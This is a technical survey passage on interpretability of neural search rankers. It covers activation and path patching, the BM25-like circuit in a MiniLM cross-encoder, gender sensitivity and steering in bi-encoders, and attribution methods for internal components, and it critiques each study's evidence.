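Their other extension looked for document length. Under the axiom LNC1, adding a word that isn't in the query should not raise a document's score. Adding one such word didn't consistently lower TAS-B's score, so they doubled the length of each document with repetitions of "guantanamo", a word found in none of the queries or documents. They compared each lengthened document with a copy that had padding tokens in place of the repetitions. Swapping activations had an effect only at the CLS position in the later layers, and no attention head had an effect comparable to those in the original study. Savolainen and colleagues conclude that the model stores document length at CLS. But a document that is half "guantanamo" is off topic as well as long, and its score could fall for either reason.

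van Marken and Petcu discovered that the original code put the filler in a different place from the one described in the paper. Every word between the two places was then one position further along in one copy than in the other, so the documents differed in more than the added word. With the filler in the right place, the added word became more important and earlier occurrences less so. Head 3.8 no longer stood out, which left 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3.

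These three heads raised the score when the extra word came at the end and lowered it when the word came at the start. A head that only counted occurrences would not behave this way, so "term-frequency head" is probably too simple a description.

Van Marken and Petcu also looked for term saturation (TFC2) by adding up to ten copies of the query term before testing the effect of one more. The extra copy lowered the score in about 8% of pairs after one added copy and in 39% after ten. They excluded these pairs. In the rest, the effects of four heads grew with the number of copies up to five, along a flattening curve, which they consider consistent with saturation. But the measure divides by the score difference that the last copy makes, which shrinks as copies accumulate. The shrinking denominator alone might therefore explain the growth.

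Shared software makes errors like the misplaced filler easier to avoid. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package of the same name that builds the paired documents and patches layers or heads in bi-encoders and cross-encoders. The package extends TransformerLens, a library for studying language models. In a demonstration on 1,000 texts from the TREC collections, Parry and colleagues added query terms to documents and compared the two types of model. Several heads in the cross-encoder responded consistently, mostly in the last layers. In the bi-encoder, the effect was spread over many heads and none responded strongly. The earlier result for TAS-B was clearer, perhaps partly because Chen and colleagues had selected the most responsive queries.

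### Gender in bi-encoders

Patching can also trace unwanted preferences. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) studied how bi-encoders respond to gendered words when gender is irrelevant to the search. They used 118 gender-neutral queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document. Every document had male, female and neutral versions. The five bi-encoders they tested tended to score the neutral version above both gendered versions, and the male version above the female one.

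The versions first had to have the same number of tokens. TAS-B and similar models split "moms" into two tokens but keep "parents" as one, so "mothers" replaced "moms". The neutral title "9 triggers of hair loss" had no word where the others had "male" or "female", so it became "9 triggers of adult hair loss".

The researchers then copied activations from the higher-scoring version into the lower-scoring one. The gendered words already had an effect before the first layer, so Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff conclude that the signal starts in the input embeddings. These pairs almost guarantee that result, because the documents differ only in their gendered words.

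In the three models based on DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, a few attention heads in the last two layers passed on most of the difference, with the strongest effects in heads 5.3 and 5.11. The researchers identified these heads with path patching, a variant of activation patching that follows one chosen connection. In the 12-layer BERT model, the strongest heads in the last layer were 11.3 and 11.11. The matching head numbers may not be a coincidence, since DistilBERT was initialised with layers copied from BERT. In MiniLM, the fifth model, more heads shared the effect.

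Replacing the outputs of these heads with their averages reduced the score differences between versions, which confirms that the heads contribute to those differences. But some of the largest differences between neutral and gendered versions remained. In many of these cases, the neutral document matched the query better because the neutral word was also in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?".

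Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff infer that the heads carry both gender and term-matching signals, but the ablation alone doesn't establish this. Removing the heads didn't reduce the difference, as it should have if they carried most of the term-matching signal, so some of that signal is probably carried elsewhere in the model. The heads also attend more to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones, which supports the inference but is only correlational evidence.

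The researchers also tried to change the preference by steering. They averaged the difference in activations between male and female versions, multiplied it by a coefficient between −5 and 5, and added the result to the activations while the model ran. The effect depended on where they added it:

- **At the embeddings of the gendered words**, steering in either direction brought the male and female scores closer together. A large added vector may simply drown out the difference between the two words, and the researchers say it could be acting as noise.
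- **At the late heads**, steering in one direction favoured female versions and steering in the other favoured male versions.

Steering at the heads gives more control, but it could alter term matching if the same heads carry both signals. Anyone running a search engine this way would need to check that ordinary results don't get worse.

### Language models that judge relevance

Changing one word is often not enough to make a relevant document irrelevant to a large language model. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, therefore replaced the whole document. For each of 100 MS MARCO queries, they paired a relevant document with an irrelevant one that BM25 had retrieved, and cut the longer document to the length of the shorter one. The prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the document answered the query. They used the model's output score for "yes" minus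 its score for "no" in place of a relevance score, and measured how much of this difference each patch restored.

In the early layers, patches had the largest effects at the document and query. In the middle layers, the largest effects were at the instruction, which followed the document and query in the prompt. From about layer 15 of 32, they were at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The same general pattern appeared in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on a second dataset, and with prompts that compared two documents.

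As with TAS-B, the setup determines where this path starts and ends, but not the route between them. Information about the document could have gone straight to the last token, so the effects at the instruction suggest that some of it passes through the instruction first. The document swap also limits the conclusion, because two unrelated documents differ in topic, vocabulary and style as well as relevance, and an early layer that represents any of these could have a large effect.

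At the last token, heads 15.4 and 31.1 had by far the largest effects. Liu and colleagues converted the output of 31.1 into scores for words and found that "yes" or "no" consistently scored highest, so this head seems to help produce the answer. At the query, heads such as 8.11 and 10.2 had the largest effects, but their effects were only about 0.1. Patching just the attention from the query to the document gave similar results, so these heads probably work partly by comparing the two texts.

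To check whether the model depends on these heads, Liu and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. The table shows the results for judging single documents (F1) and for reranking BM25's top 20 documents, each scored separately (nDCG@10).

| Heads replaced | F1 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.60 |
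| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Top 20 at the last token | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| All of these top heads (80) | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Without 80 of its 1,024 heads, the model judged relevance no better than chance, and its reranking had an nDCG@10 of 0.51, the same as BM25's original order. The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters. But most of the damage to F1 came from heads at the last token, which may be needed to answer any yes-or-no question. Testing the damaged model on questions unrelated to search would show whether it had lost the ability to judge relevance or only to express its judgement. Liu and colleagues don't claim that these heads are sufficient for the task.

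Individual heads can also have little effect when only the instructions change. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) studied prompts that give the model a role. Patching single heads produced low scores at every part of the prompt, and ablating the ten strongest heads at the query or document had minimal effect.

### Models that output document identifiers

A generative retrieval model learns a collection of documents during training and answers a query with a document's identifier, without comparing the query with the text of each document. *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models* (Reusch and Belinkov, 2025) studies versions of T5-large in which every document has its own token in the vocabulary. An encoder reads the query, and a decoder with 24 layers scores all the identifiers. Each decoder layer has self-attention, a feed-forward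 layer and cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder.

To find out which half of the model stores the documents, they trained four more models, leaving a different ten documents out of each one's training data. They then combined the encoder of each new model with the decoder of the full one. The full model had ranked all 40 of the omitted documents first for their queries, and the combined models still ranked 31 of them first. Even with an ordinary T5 encoder that had no retrieval training, most of the documents that had ranked first still did. The decoder must therefore store most of what the model needs to identify a document.

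Reusch and Belinkov divided the decoder into three stages. Throughout a stage, they replaced the output of one type of component with zero, its average output over many queries, or its output in the original T5. The table shows how often the relevant document lost first place in the model trained on 10,000 documents.

| Component and replacement | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–17 | Layers 18–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
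| Feed-forward, zero | 92.9% | 7.8% | 96.7% |
| Feed-forward, average | 0.8% | 5.6% | 48.2% |
| Feed-forward, original T5 | 5.3% | 7.1% | 74.5% |
| Cross-attention, zero | 4.3% | 21.7% | 39.7% |
| Cross-attention, average | 4.6% | 20.5% | 42.9% |
| Cross-attention, original T5 | 7.6% | 17.9% | 34.1% |

The effect of replacing the early feed-forward layers' output depends on the replacement value. Setting the output to zero ruins retrieval, but replacing it with an average does almost no harm. The later layers need some output from these early layers, but it can be the same for every query. Reusch and Belinkov call this the priming stage because the output prepares later cross-attention.

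In the middle stage, called bridging, cross-attention brings in information about the query. For "who wrote the harry potter books", the output of head 16.1 was closest to words such as "books", "authors" and the French "ouvrage". In the last stage, called interaction, feed-forward layers use this information to raise the score of the correct identifier. Replacing the output of these layers with that of the original T5 also reduces performance the most, so retrieval training probably changed them more than the other components.

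Reusch and Belinkov then kept only the parts that seemed necessary. They removed all self-attention and the early cross-attention, and fixed the feed-forward layers of the first two stages at their average outputs. This left 23 of the 72 components responding to the query. On the smallest collection, the reduced model placed a relevant document first for 94% as many test queries as the full model did. For four other models, the figure was 78% to 82%. This is stronger evidence than ablation alone because it shows that the remaining parts can reproduce most of the full model's performance. The result applies only to models with one token per document, and the training procedure could lead other models to work differently.

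### Effects, routes and algorithms

The direction of a patch can change which components seem important. Most of the head-patching experiments above copied activations from the high-scoring run into the low-scoring one, which practitioners call denoising. Copying in the opposite direction is called noising. A practitioners' guide, *how to use and interpret activation patching*, warns that the two are not symmetric. Suppose two heads are active in the run on document A and inactive in the run on document B, and that they account for the whole difference in score. The results depend on how the ranker combines them:

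| The higher score needs | Copy one head from A into B | Copy one head from B into A |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | No change | The whole difference disappears |
| Either head | The whole difference returns | No change |
| Half from each head | Half the difference returns | Half the difference disappears |

Denoising one head at a time would miss both heads if the ranker needs them together, and noising or ablating one at a time would miss both if either is enough. Such redundancy could explain why ablating Llama's strongest heads at the document did so little damage, and Liu and colleagues suggest that other components hold the same information. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examine these hidden interactions more generally and argue that ranking components by their individual effects can miss parts of a mechanism and give different results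 for different prompts. Patching groups of components can reveal some interactions, but the 72 heads of TAS-B already form 2,556 pairs.

If copying head 0.9's output reliably raises a document's score, the output may act directly on the final vector, or it may change what heads 1.6 and 2.3 do. Path patching can separate these possibilities by letting the copied output reach only one chosen component.

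The size of a head's effect also does not show what the head computes. A head with an effect of 0.6 on the Quebec pair might detect the repeated word, respond to any place name, or respond to the missing "It". A researcher could use new pairs to distinguish these possibilities. If "Toronto" replaces the second "Quebec" in A, a head that detects repetition should lose most of its effect, while one that responds to any place name should keep it. If "That" replaces "It" in B, a head that responds to the missing "It" should lose its effect, while one that detects repetition should keep it.

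## Tracing a full circuit: a cross-encoder that computes something like BM25

Activation patching revealed several heads in TAS-B that respond to repeated words, but not whether the later heads use the output of the earlier ones. To explain a score step by step, we also need to know which parts pass information to which. Lu and colleagues worked this out for ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, a cross-encoder with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They traced information about matching words from the embeddings to the relevance score and concluded that the network computes a version of BM25 that also counts words of similar meaning.

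### Path patching

Suppose copying head S's output raises a document's score by 6 points. S may add 2 of those points directly, 3 by changing head R's output, and 1 by changing head M's output. Activation patching measures only the total, while path patching measures each route separately.

The technique comes from research on language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to find 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model predict who receives something. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Lu and colleagues' version takes four runs. Let A be a document with an extra query word and B the same document without it.

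1. Run the ranker on B and save every activation.
2. Run it on A and save every activation.
3. Run it on B again, but replace the output of S with its output from A. Hold every other component at its value from run 1, except R, which computes a new output.
4. Run it on B once more with R's new output in place. Later components respond as usual, and the change in score is the effect of the route from S to R.

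In run 3, nothing between S and R can react, so R's output can change only because of what it receives directly from S.

The search works backwards from the end of the network. The researchers first use the score itself as R and test every head to find the ones that change the score directly. They then treat those heads as receivers, test which earlier heads affect them, and repeat this back to the embeddings. Lu and colleagues ran this search on 2,000 random pairs from their TFC1 and STMC1 datasets. In the STMC1 pairs, the extra word is similar to a query word, and they chose it from 20 GPT-4o suggestions by how close its embedding was to the query word's.

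Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to arbitrary sets of routes and noted that the results may not hold for other data. Here A and B differ only in one matching word, so the search could find only the parts that handle matching words. It would miss a head that responds to how clearly a document is written, because that head's output would be almost the same for both. To work out what the heads compute, Lu and colleagues compared the heads' attention weights with known quantities such as word similarity and IDF.

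### One query through the circuit

Lu and colleagues illustrate the circuit with the query "Where is Wellesley" and the document "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts." They found the circuit's parts in reverse order, but it is easier to follow from the start.

| Part | Location | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| IDF vector | Embedding matrix | Holds a number for each token that reflects how rare it is |
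| Matching heads | 13 heads in layers 0 to 8, including 2.1, 4.9 and 7.9 | Find the same or similar words in the document |
| Query contextualization heads | 8.10, 9.11 | Spread match information from rare query words to the whole query |
| Relevance scoring heads | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | Move match information to CLS, with more weight for rare words |

In a matching head, a query word attends mostly to copies of itself and a little to similar words. "Wellesley" in the query might give a weight of 0.5 to "Wellesley" in the document and 0.1 to "college". The sum of a query word's attention over the whole document, here 0.6, is a soft term frequency, which Lu and colleagues call the Matching Score. In the 13 matching heads, the attention weight between two words had an average correlation of 0.50 with the similarity of their embeddings, compared with 0.13 in other heads.

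Lu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of all 13 heads with their averages. The average relevance score fell from 5.146 to −4.394 for documents with an extra query word, and from −1.998 to −4.611 for documents with a similar word instead. Converted to probabilities of relevance with the usual sigmoid function, these are falls from about 99% to 1% and from about 12% to 1%. The network clearly depends on these heads, and Vast and colleagues later found eight of them among the model's ten most important heads by an attribution method. But because both sets of documents had similarly low scores after the ablation, the network may have lost the ability to detect matches, or it may have been damaged so badly that it gives every document a low score. Ablating 13 other heads for comparison would help distinguish these explanations.

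BM25 also gives less and less credit for repeated words. To look for this saturation, Lu and colleagues wrote documents with pronouns in place of a query term and then restored the term one occurrence at a time. In most matching heads, attention to the term rose sharply with the first occurrence and only slightly with later ones. Softmax alone can produce this pattern, because it makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. Suppose that, before softmax divides by the total, each copy of the word has weight w and all other tokens together have weight C. The share of attention that n copies receive is

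nw / (nw + C) = n / (n + C/w)

This is the same curve as TF / (TF + k₁) in BM25, with C/w in place of k₁. If C/w is 1.2, two copies receive 1.375 times as much attention as one, and three receive 1.571 times as much as one. The network therefore doesn't need a separate mechanism for saturation, and we should expect saturation in almost any head that attends to matching words.

The comparison with BM25 is weakest for document length. BM25 gives a match less credit in a longer document. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant sentences to documents. The main text of their paper reports that attention to the query terms fell, as BM25 would suggest, but the appendix and its graph caption report that it rose. *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, also reports a rise, so the main text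 appears to be wrong. Attention rose for matching and non-matching words alike, while the relevance score fell. The matching heads respond to length, but a higher Matching Score can't by itself explain a lower relevance score, so some other part of the network must apply the penalty. Lu and colleagues suggest that the network learns to disentangle the mixed signals, but they did not trace how.

Heads 8.10 and 9.11 then pass information between the words of the query. Every query word attends mainly to one or two of the rarer query words, and attention correlates with IDF at 0.78 and 0.83. Information about the match on "Wellesley" can therefore reach "where" and "is". BM25 has no such step because it scores each query term independently. This step makes the rest of the circuit harder to interpret, since a later head that attends to "is" may be reading information about the match on "Wellesley".

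Finally, heads 10.1, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.10 carry the information from the query to the CLS position. These four heads had by far the largest direct effects on the score. Exact matches had larger effects than similar words, but the effects of the individual heads had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets, so both kinds of match seem to reach the score through the same heads.

These heads could combine term frequency and IDF through attention's usual weighted sum. If a head's attention weights are higher for rarer words, and each word's value vector contains its soft term frequency, the head adds up IDF times term frequency over the query, much as BM25 does. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.8 to "Wellesley" and 0.1 each to "where" and "is", and their soft term frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the total is 0.48 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.55, nearly all of it from "Wellesley". Unlike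 in BM25, the weights must sum to 1, so a second rare word in the query would take weight away from the first.

The attention weights mostly fit this account. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues report correlations with IDF of 0.88 for head 10.1, 0.78 for 10.4 and 0.80 for 10.7. They describe 10.10 as attending to common words, but its correlation is 0.21. A head that preferred common words should have a negative correlation, so 10.10 is probably just less selective.

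Lu and colleagues also checked whether the preference for rare words could come from the matching heads. Path patching from those heads to the query vectors of the relevance scoring heads had almost no effect. However, attention weights also depend on key vectors, which bring information from the individual query words into the calculation, so patching the key vectors would have been a more direct test.

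A later experiment supports the idea that information about the document can reach CLS through the query. In *MICE*, Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) retrained a cross-encoder of the same type while preventing CLS from attending to the document. On web search queries, the average nDCG@10 was 0.640, compared with 0.638 for the ordinary model. On BEIR, a benchmark covering many other fields, it rose from 0.447 to 0.502, although part of this gain came from also restricting attention to and from the separator tokens. The route through the query is therefore sufficient, but the original network may also use other routes, since a retrained network can learn to rely on whichever ones remain open.

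### Where the network stores IDF

To find a word's IDF, BM25 uses counts from the whole collection. A cross-encoder reads only one query and one document at a time, so its information about how rare a word is must come from its parameters. Lu and colleagues looked for it in the embedding matrix W, which has one row for each of the 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simpler ones, starting with the largest:

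W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction in the embedding space, each u has one entry per token, and each σ scales its component. A token's embedding is therefore σ₁ times its entry in u₁ along v₁, plus σ₂ times its entry in u₂ along v₂, and so on. The entries of u₁ had a correlation of −0.71 with IDF in MS MARCO, so rarer words tend to have lower entries, and u₁ alone accounts for about half of the variation in IDF (0.71² ≈ 0.5).

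The network probably had much of this IDF information before it was trained to rank. *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) trained linear probes to predict IDF from embeddings. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.97 for ordinary BERT, and training BERT for ranking hardly changed it. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) had already found that the directions of greatest variance in older word embeddings, such as word2vec and GloVe, reflect word frequency. IDF-like directions are therefore common in word embeddings and not specific to rankers.

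Training for ranking seems to change how the network uses this information. In ordinary BERT, Choi and colleagues found no head in the last layer whose attention from CLS clearly followed IDF; the highest correlation was 0.08. After training for ranking, two heads had correlations above 0.5. They studied BERT and two versions of ColBERT, not the MiniLM cross-encoder, but the result fits what Lu and colleagues found in head 10.1.

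### Editing a word's importance

If the network uses u₁ as a table of IDF values, changing a word's entry should change how much a match on that word counts. Lu and colleagues tested this with two artificial documents, "computer computer computer" and "science science science", and the query "computer science department number". They then edited the entry for "computer". Since rare words have low entries, lowering it should make the network treat the word as rarer.

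The scores moved as predicted. When the edit made "computer" rarer, the "computer" document's score rose, and by more than the "science" document's score. The opposite edit lowered the "computer" document's score. Larger edits generally had larger effects, with a few small reversals. Attention from CLS to the edited word in head 10.1 followed the same pattern, which supports the proposed route from the embedding to the score.

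This is better evidence than a correlation, but the edit changes more than the weight of a match. It alters the word's embedding in both the query and the document, so it also affects the matching heads. A large shared component could strengthen the match by making the two copies of "computer" more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because a large edit in either direction would make the copies more alike, and only one direction raised the score.

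Lu and colleagues also tried using such edits to stop offensive words from raising a document's rank. They inserted single words from a public list of obscene and offensive terms into harmless documents and kept the 17,537 cases in which the insertion raised the relevance score significantly. After they reduced the inserted word's importance, the altered document ranked below the harmless original in 80.4% of cases. The edited model had an nDCG of 0.986, which they describe as a 1.39% drop in ranking performance. This implies a baseline of 1, which no ranker would reach on human relevance judgements, so they probably compared the edited model's rankings with those of the original model.

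The edit may work by erasing much of the word's meaning rather than by lowering its IDF. Lu and colleagues give −1,200 as an example scaling factor. A change that large in one direction probably outweighs the rest of the word's embedding, and BERT-type networks then rescale the result, so little of the original meaning may survive. An equally large edit in a random direction would show whether the IDF direction matters. The edit also affects every search that involves the word, including searches for the word's history, where matching it would be useful.

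In another small experiment, Lu and colleagues adapted the model to NFCorpus, a collection about nutrition. Adjusting the IDF entries for this collection before fine-tuning the whole network gave the best nDCG@1, which considers only the top result. Without this adjustment, fine-tuning only the embedding matrix did about as well as fine-tuning the whole network. They used only three random seeds and call the findings preliminary.

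### Rebuilding the score from the circuit

The most direct test of the account is whether the signals in the circuit can predict the network's scores. Lu and colleagues combined them in a linear formula:

score ≈ Σ (αᵢIᵢ + βᵢMᵢ + γᵢIᵢMᵢ)

The sum runs over the tokens of the query. Iᵢ is the token's entry in u₁ with the sign reversed, so that rare words have high values. Mᵢ is its Matching Score, a weighted total over the 13 matching heads. The product IᵢMᵢ corresponds to IDF times term frequency. Lu and colleagues used linear regression to choose the weights that best reproduced the cross-encoder's scores.

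They used queries of up to five tokens, fitted the formula on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.816 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25 with tuned constants. The squared correlations mean that the formula accounts for about 67% of the variance in the scores and BM25 for about 18%.

The fit is impressive for so few ingredients, but the comparison with BM25 favours the formula. BM25 uses word counts and two adjustable constants, while the formula uses attention weights from the network it is supposed to explain and many coefficients fitted to that network's scores by regression. Computing those attention weights requires running the cross-encoder, so the formula can't predict a score from the text alone. Flexibility alone doesn't explain the result, since random features gave a correlation of about zero in a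 later test. A harder test would be to fit the same kind of formula to ordinary word counts, or to attention weights from 13 other heads.

The fit doesn't show that the network multiplies term frequency by IDF, either. The formula includes each signal separately as well as their product, and Lu and colleagues report only how well the whole formula fits. The product is the part that most resembles BM25, but it would contribute very little if the formula fit almost as well without it.

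Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might implement another term-matching formula, such as the older TF-IDF, which multiplies term frequency by IDF without BM25's length penalty and often without saturation. There is little evidence for BM25 in particular, because softmax produces saturation anyway and the length effect in the matching heads has the wrong sign. There is much better evidence that the network finds exact and similar matches and gives more weight to rare words.

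About a third of the variance remains unexplained. Lu and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including nonlinear steps that a linear formula can't capture, attention heads that other datasets might reveal, and knowledge from pretraining. They also left the role of the feed-forward layers mostly unexplored. These layers could matter together even if no single one seems essential. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 could usually still do its task when they removed any one feed-forward layer except the first, but failed when they removed all the feed-forward layers after the first.

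### Results on twelve datasets

Lu and colleagues then applied the formula to 12 datasets on topics including Covid research, finance and fact-checking. For each query, BM25 selected ten documents. The table shows median results, and the two correlation columns measure agreement with the cross-encoder.

| Method | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder | | | 0.500 |
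| Formula from the circuit | 0.840 | 0.762 | 0.431 |
| BM25 | 0.457 | 0.464 | 0.500 |
| Random features | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.356 |

The formula's scores correlated with the cross-encoder's much better than BM25's did, but the formula ranked documents worse than BM25. One likely reason is that the correlation seems to combine documents from many queries. A formula can then achieve a high correlation by predicting which queries tend to have high-scoring documents, which doesn't help order the results for any one query.

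Lu and colleagues emphasise that the formula reaches 88% of the cross-encoder's nDCG@10. That figure looks better than it is because there are only ten documents to reorder, so even random features do fairly well. The average scores were 0.350 for random features, 0.451 for the formula, 0.510 for the cross-encoder and 0.527 for BM25. The formula therefore closes about 63% of the gap between random features and the cross-encoder. Because BM25 scored slightly higher than the cross-encoder here, we can't learn much from this test about what makes cross-encoders better than BM25 elsewhere.

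The researchers also fitted new weights for each query length, using 80% of the new data. The results show that the same ingredients are useful in other fields, but they don't show that a formula fitted to web searches would work there unchanged.

### Comparing the circuit with an attribution map

For the query "Where is Wellesley", an attribution map might give most of the credit to the two occurrences of "Wellesley", one in the query and one in the document, and a little to "college" and "Massachusetts". The circuit would explain this map by showing how the two occurrences interact. Matching heads connect them, and the relevance scoring heads weight the match heavily because "Wellesley" is rare.

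The circuit also lets us predict how the ranker will respond to documents that the map doesn't cover. If we add "Wellesley" to the document several more times, each addition should increase the attention to the word by less than the one before. For this query, a document that reads only "Wellesley Wellesley Wellesley" should score higher than "Is is is", although neither answers the question. We can't make either prediction from the map alone, because rankers with the same attributions for the original document can respond very differently to such changes.

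Other predictions concern changes to the network itself. Lowering the IDF of "Wellesley" in the embedding matrix should reduce the attention it receives from CLS in head 10.1, which should lower the score. Lu and colleagues observed this pattern on average across their test queries. An attribution map describes how the existing network treats an input, so it cannot predict the effect of editing a particular parameter.

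A map can also cover influences that the circuit leaves out. With a method such as integrated gradients, the attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline score, including the feed-forward layers' contribution. The example document answers the question by naming a state. If that raises the document's score, a map could attribute some of the increase to "Massachusetts". The circuit would account for that attribution only if a matching head treated "where" and "Massachusetts" as similar words.

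## Attribution scores for internal components, across models and domains

Lu and colleagues used path patching to explain one cross-encoder in detail, but the method needs separate runs for every pair of components that might pass information to each other. Repeating it for several models and many datasets would take a great deal of computation. Component attribution needs less computation. It gives each attention head or neuron a number for its influence on the relevance score, using much the same methods that measure the influence of input words.

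### Neuron integrated gradients

Integrated gradients move the input step by step from a blank baseline to the real text. Every neuron inside the network changes along the way. Neuron integrated gradients (NIG) multiply each small change in a neuron by the output's sensitivity to that neuron, and add up the products:

NIG(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂y) × (dy/dt) dt

Here y is the neuron's activation, t is the fraction of the path covered, and P is the predicted probability of relevance. A neuron scores highly only if its activation changes while the output is sensitive to it.

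Suppose the output is the product of two neurons, y₁ × y₂, which rise steadily from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1, so that at fraction t their values are 2t and t. The first neuron gets ∫ t × 2 dt = 1 and the second gets ∫ 2t × 1 dt = 1, which add up to the final output of 2. A network that outputs y₁/2 + y₂ also gives each neuron a score of 1, so these scores, like word scores, don't show how the parts combine. Yet setting the first neuron to zero lowers the product by 2 and the sum by only 1.

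The scores add up to the whole change in output only if the chosen neurons carry all the information that passes from input to output. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each layer, so the neurons of one layer generally account for only part of the change.

Vast and colleagues adapted the formula to ranking by replacing P with σ(z₊ − z₋), where σ is the sigmoid function and z₊ and z₋ are the ranker's scores for a relevant and a non-relevant passage for the same query. With scores of 3 and 1, this gives σ(2), or about 0.88. A neuron that adds 1 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. A neuron that responds to clear writing could therefore have a high attribution score under the original formula and one near zero under this version. They used padding tokens for the baseline, as in *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* by Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020).

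### Attribution patching

The small cross-encoder that Lu and colleagues studied has 144 attention heads and 18,432 feed-forward neurons. Activation patching would need 18,576 runs to test each of them on a single pair of documents. Attribution patching estimates all these effects from one run on each document and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the estimate as

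estimated effect = ∇M · δ

where M is the output, ∇M is its gradient with respect to the component's activation in the first run, and δ is the difference between that activation and the one from the second run. If a head's output has two entries that differ by 2 and −1 between the documents, and the gradient is 0.4 and 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The estimate is exact if the output depends on the activation along a straight line, and it can be badly wrong if the line curves.

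### The same techniques for inputs, training data and components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that three research communities have been using the same techniques under different names. Each community uses a function to assign a number to every item on a list, and the only difference is whether the items are input features, training examples, or internal components.

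| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change or remove items directly | Deleting a word | Retraining without one example | Path patching |
| Average over many subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Plain gradients | Comparing training and test gradients | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear formula | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

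Datamodels retrains a network on many subsets of its training data and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per training example, much as LIME fits one per word. For rankers, these coefficients might show which MS MARCO examples led a model to favour the opening words of a document.

The shared mathematics also makes gaps easier to see. Second-order methods, which use the curvature of the output as well as its slope, existed for inputs and training data, but Zhang and colleagues listed none for components. Zhang and Wang's correction of attribution patching, discussed below, is a second-order method for components.

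Component scores can distinguish between two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The networks must receive the same integrated gradients for their inputs, but their component scores can differ because their internal parts differ. However, a list of important heads doesn't explain how the mechanism works. A high score for head 4.9 doesn't show that the head matches words, which later heads use its output, or whether they add that output to something else or multiply it. In their own comparison of methods, Vast and colleagues list the lack of information about components' roles as the weakness of NIG, so they combined it with several other techniques.

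### Three cross-encoders on ten datasets

Vast and colleagues compared three cross-encoders based on BERT. MiniLM is the model in which Lu and colleagues found the BM25-like circuit.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads | Original training, before ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 33 million | 12 | 144 | Imitating a larger model's attention |
| MonoBERT-base | 110 million | 12 | 144 | Predicting hidden words and whether two sentences are consecutive |
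| MonoBERT-large | 340 million | 24 | 384 | Same as MonoBERT-base |

MonoBERT-base has the same depth as MiniLM and the same original training as MonoBERT-large, which helps separate the effects of depth and original training. However, the three models also learned to rank with different loss functions.

The test data included 226 queries from the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 to 2022, which resemble the models' training data. Six other datasets covered nutrition and medicine (NFCorpus), finance (FiQA), Covid research (TREC-COVID), biomedicine (BioASQ), news (Robust04) and general questions (Natural Questions). The models were about equally good at reordering BM25's top 100 passages. MiniLM had an average nDCG@10 of 0.53 and the other two had 0.52, compared with 0.41 for BM25. On BioASQ, all three did slightly worse than BM25.

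For each dataset, Vast and colleagues listed the 1% of components with the highest NIG scores. A larger share of attention heads than of feed-forward neurons appeared on these lists. MiniLM's lists for the six other domains had many components in common. For both MonoBERT models, almost no component was on all six lists. Vast and colleagues conclude that the larger models rely on different components in different domains, while MiniLM has a more consistent mechanism.

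Vast and colleagues also report that some components are important only outside web search, because the overlap of the six lists contains components that are missing from the overlap of all ten. But adding lists can never enlarge an overlap and will usually shrink it, whatever the added datasets contain. Leaving out four other datasets would have been a useful comparison. A large model may also have many components with nearly equal scores, so small differences between datasets could change which of them reach the top 1%. Vast and colleagues did not ablate the components that seemed specific to one domain, which would have tested whether the model needs them there.

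### Closing off most of the attention

The next experiment used an information bottleneck, which restricts how much information can pass through a network while keeping its output about the same. *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) had already applied this method to a BERT-large reranker, mixing a layer's output with random noise and learning how much noise could be added to each entry without changing the prediction. Tokens that tolerated little noise got high scores. Deleting the highest-scoring tokens lowered the predicted probability by 0.565 on average, compared with 0.265 for integrated gradients, 0.135 for random tokens and 0.043 for LIME.

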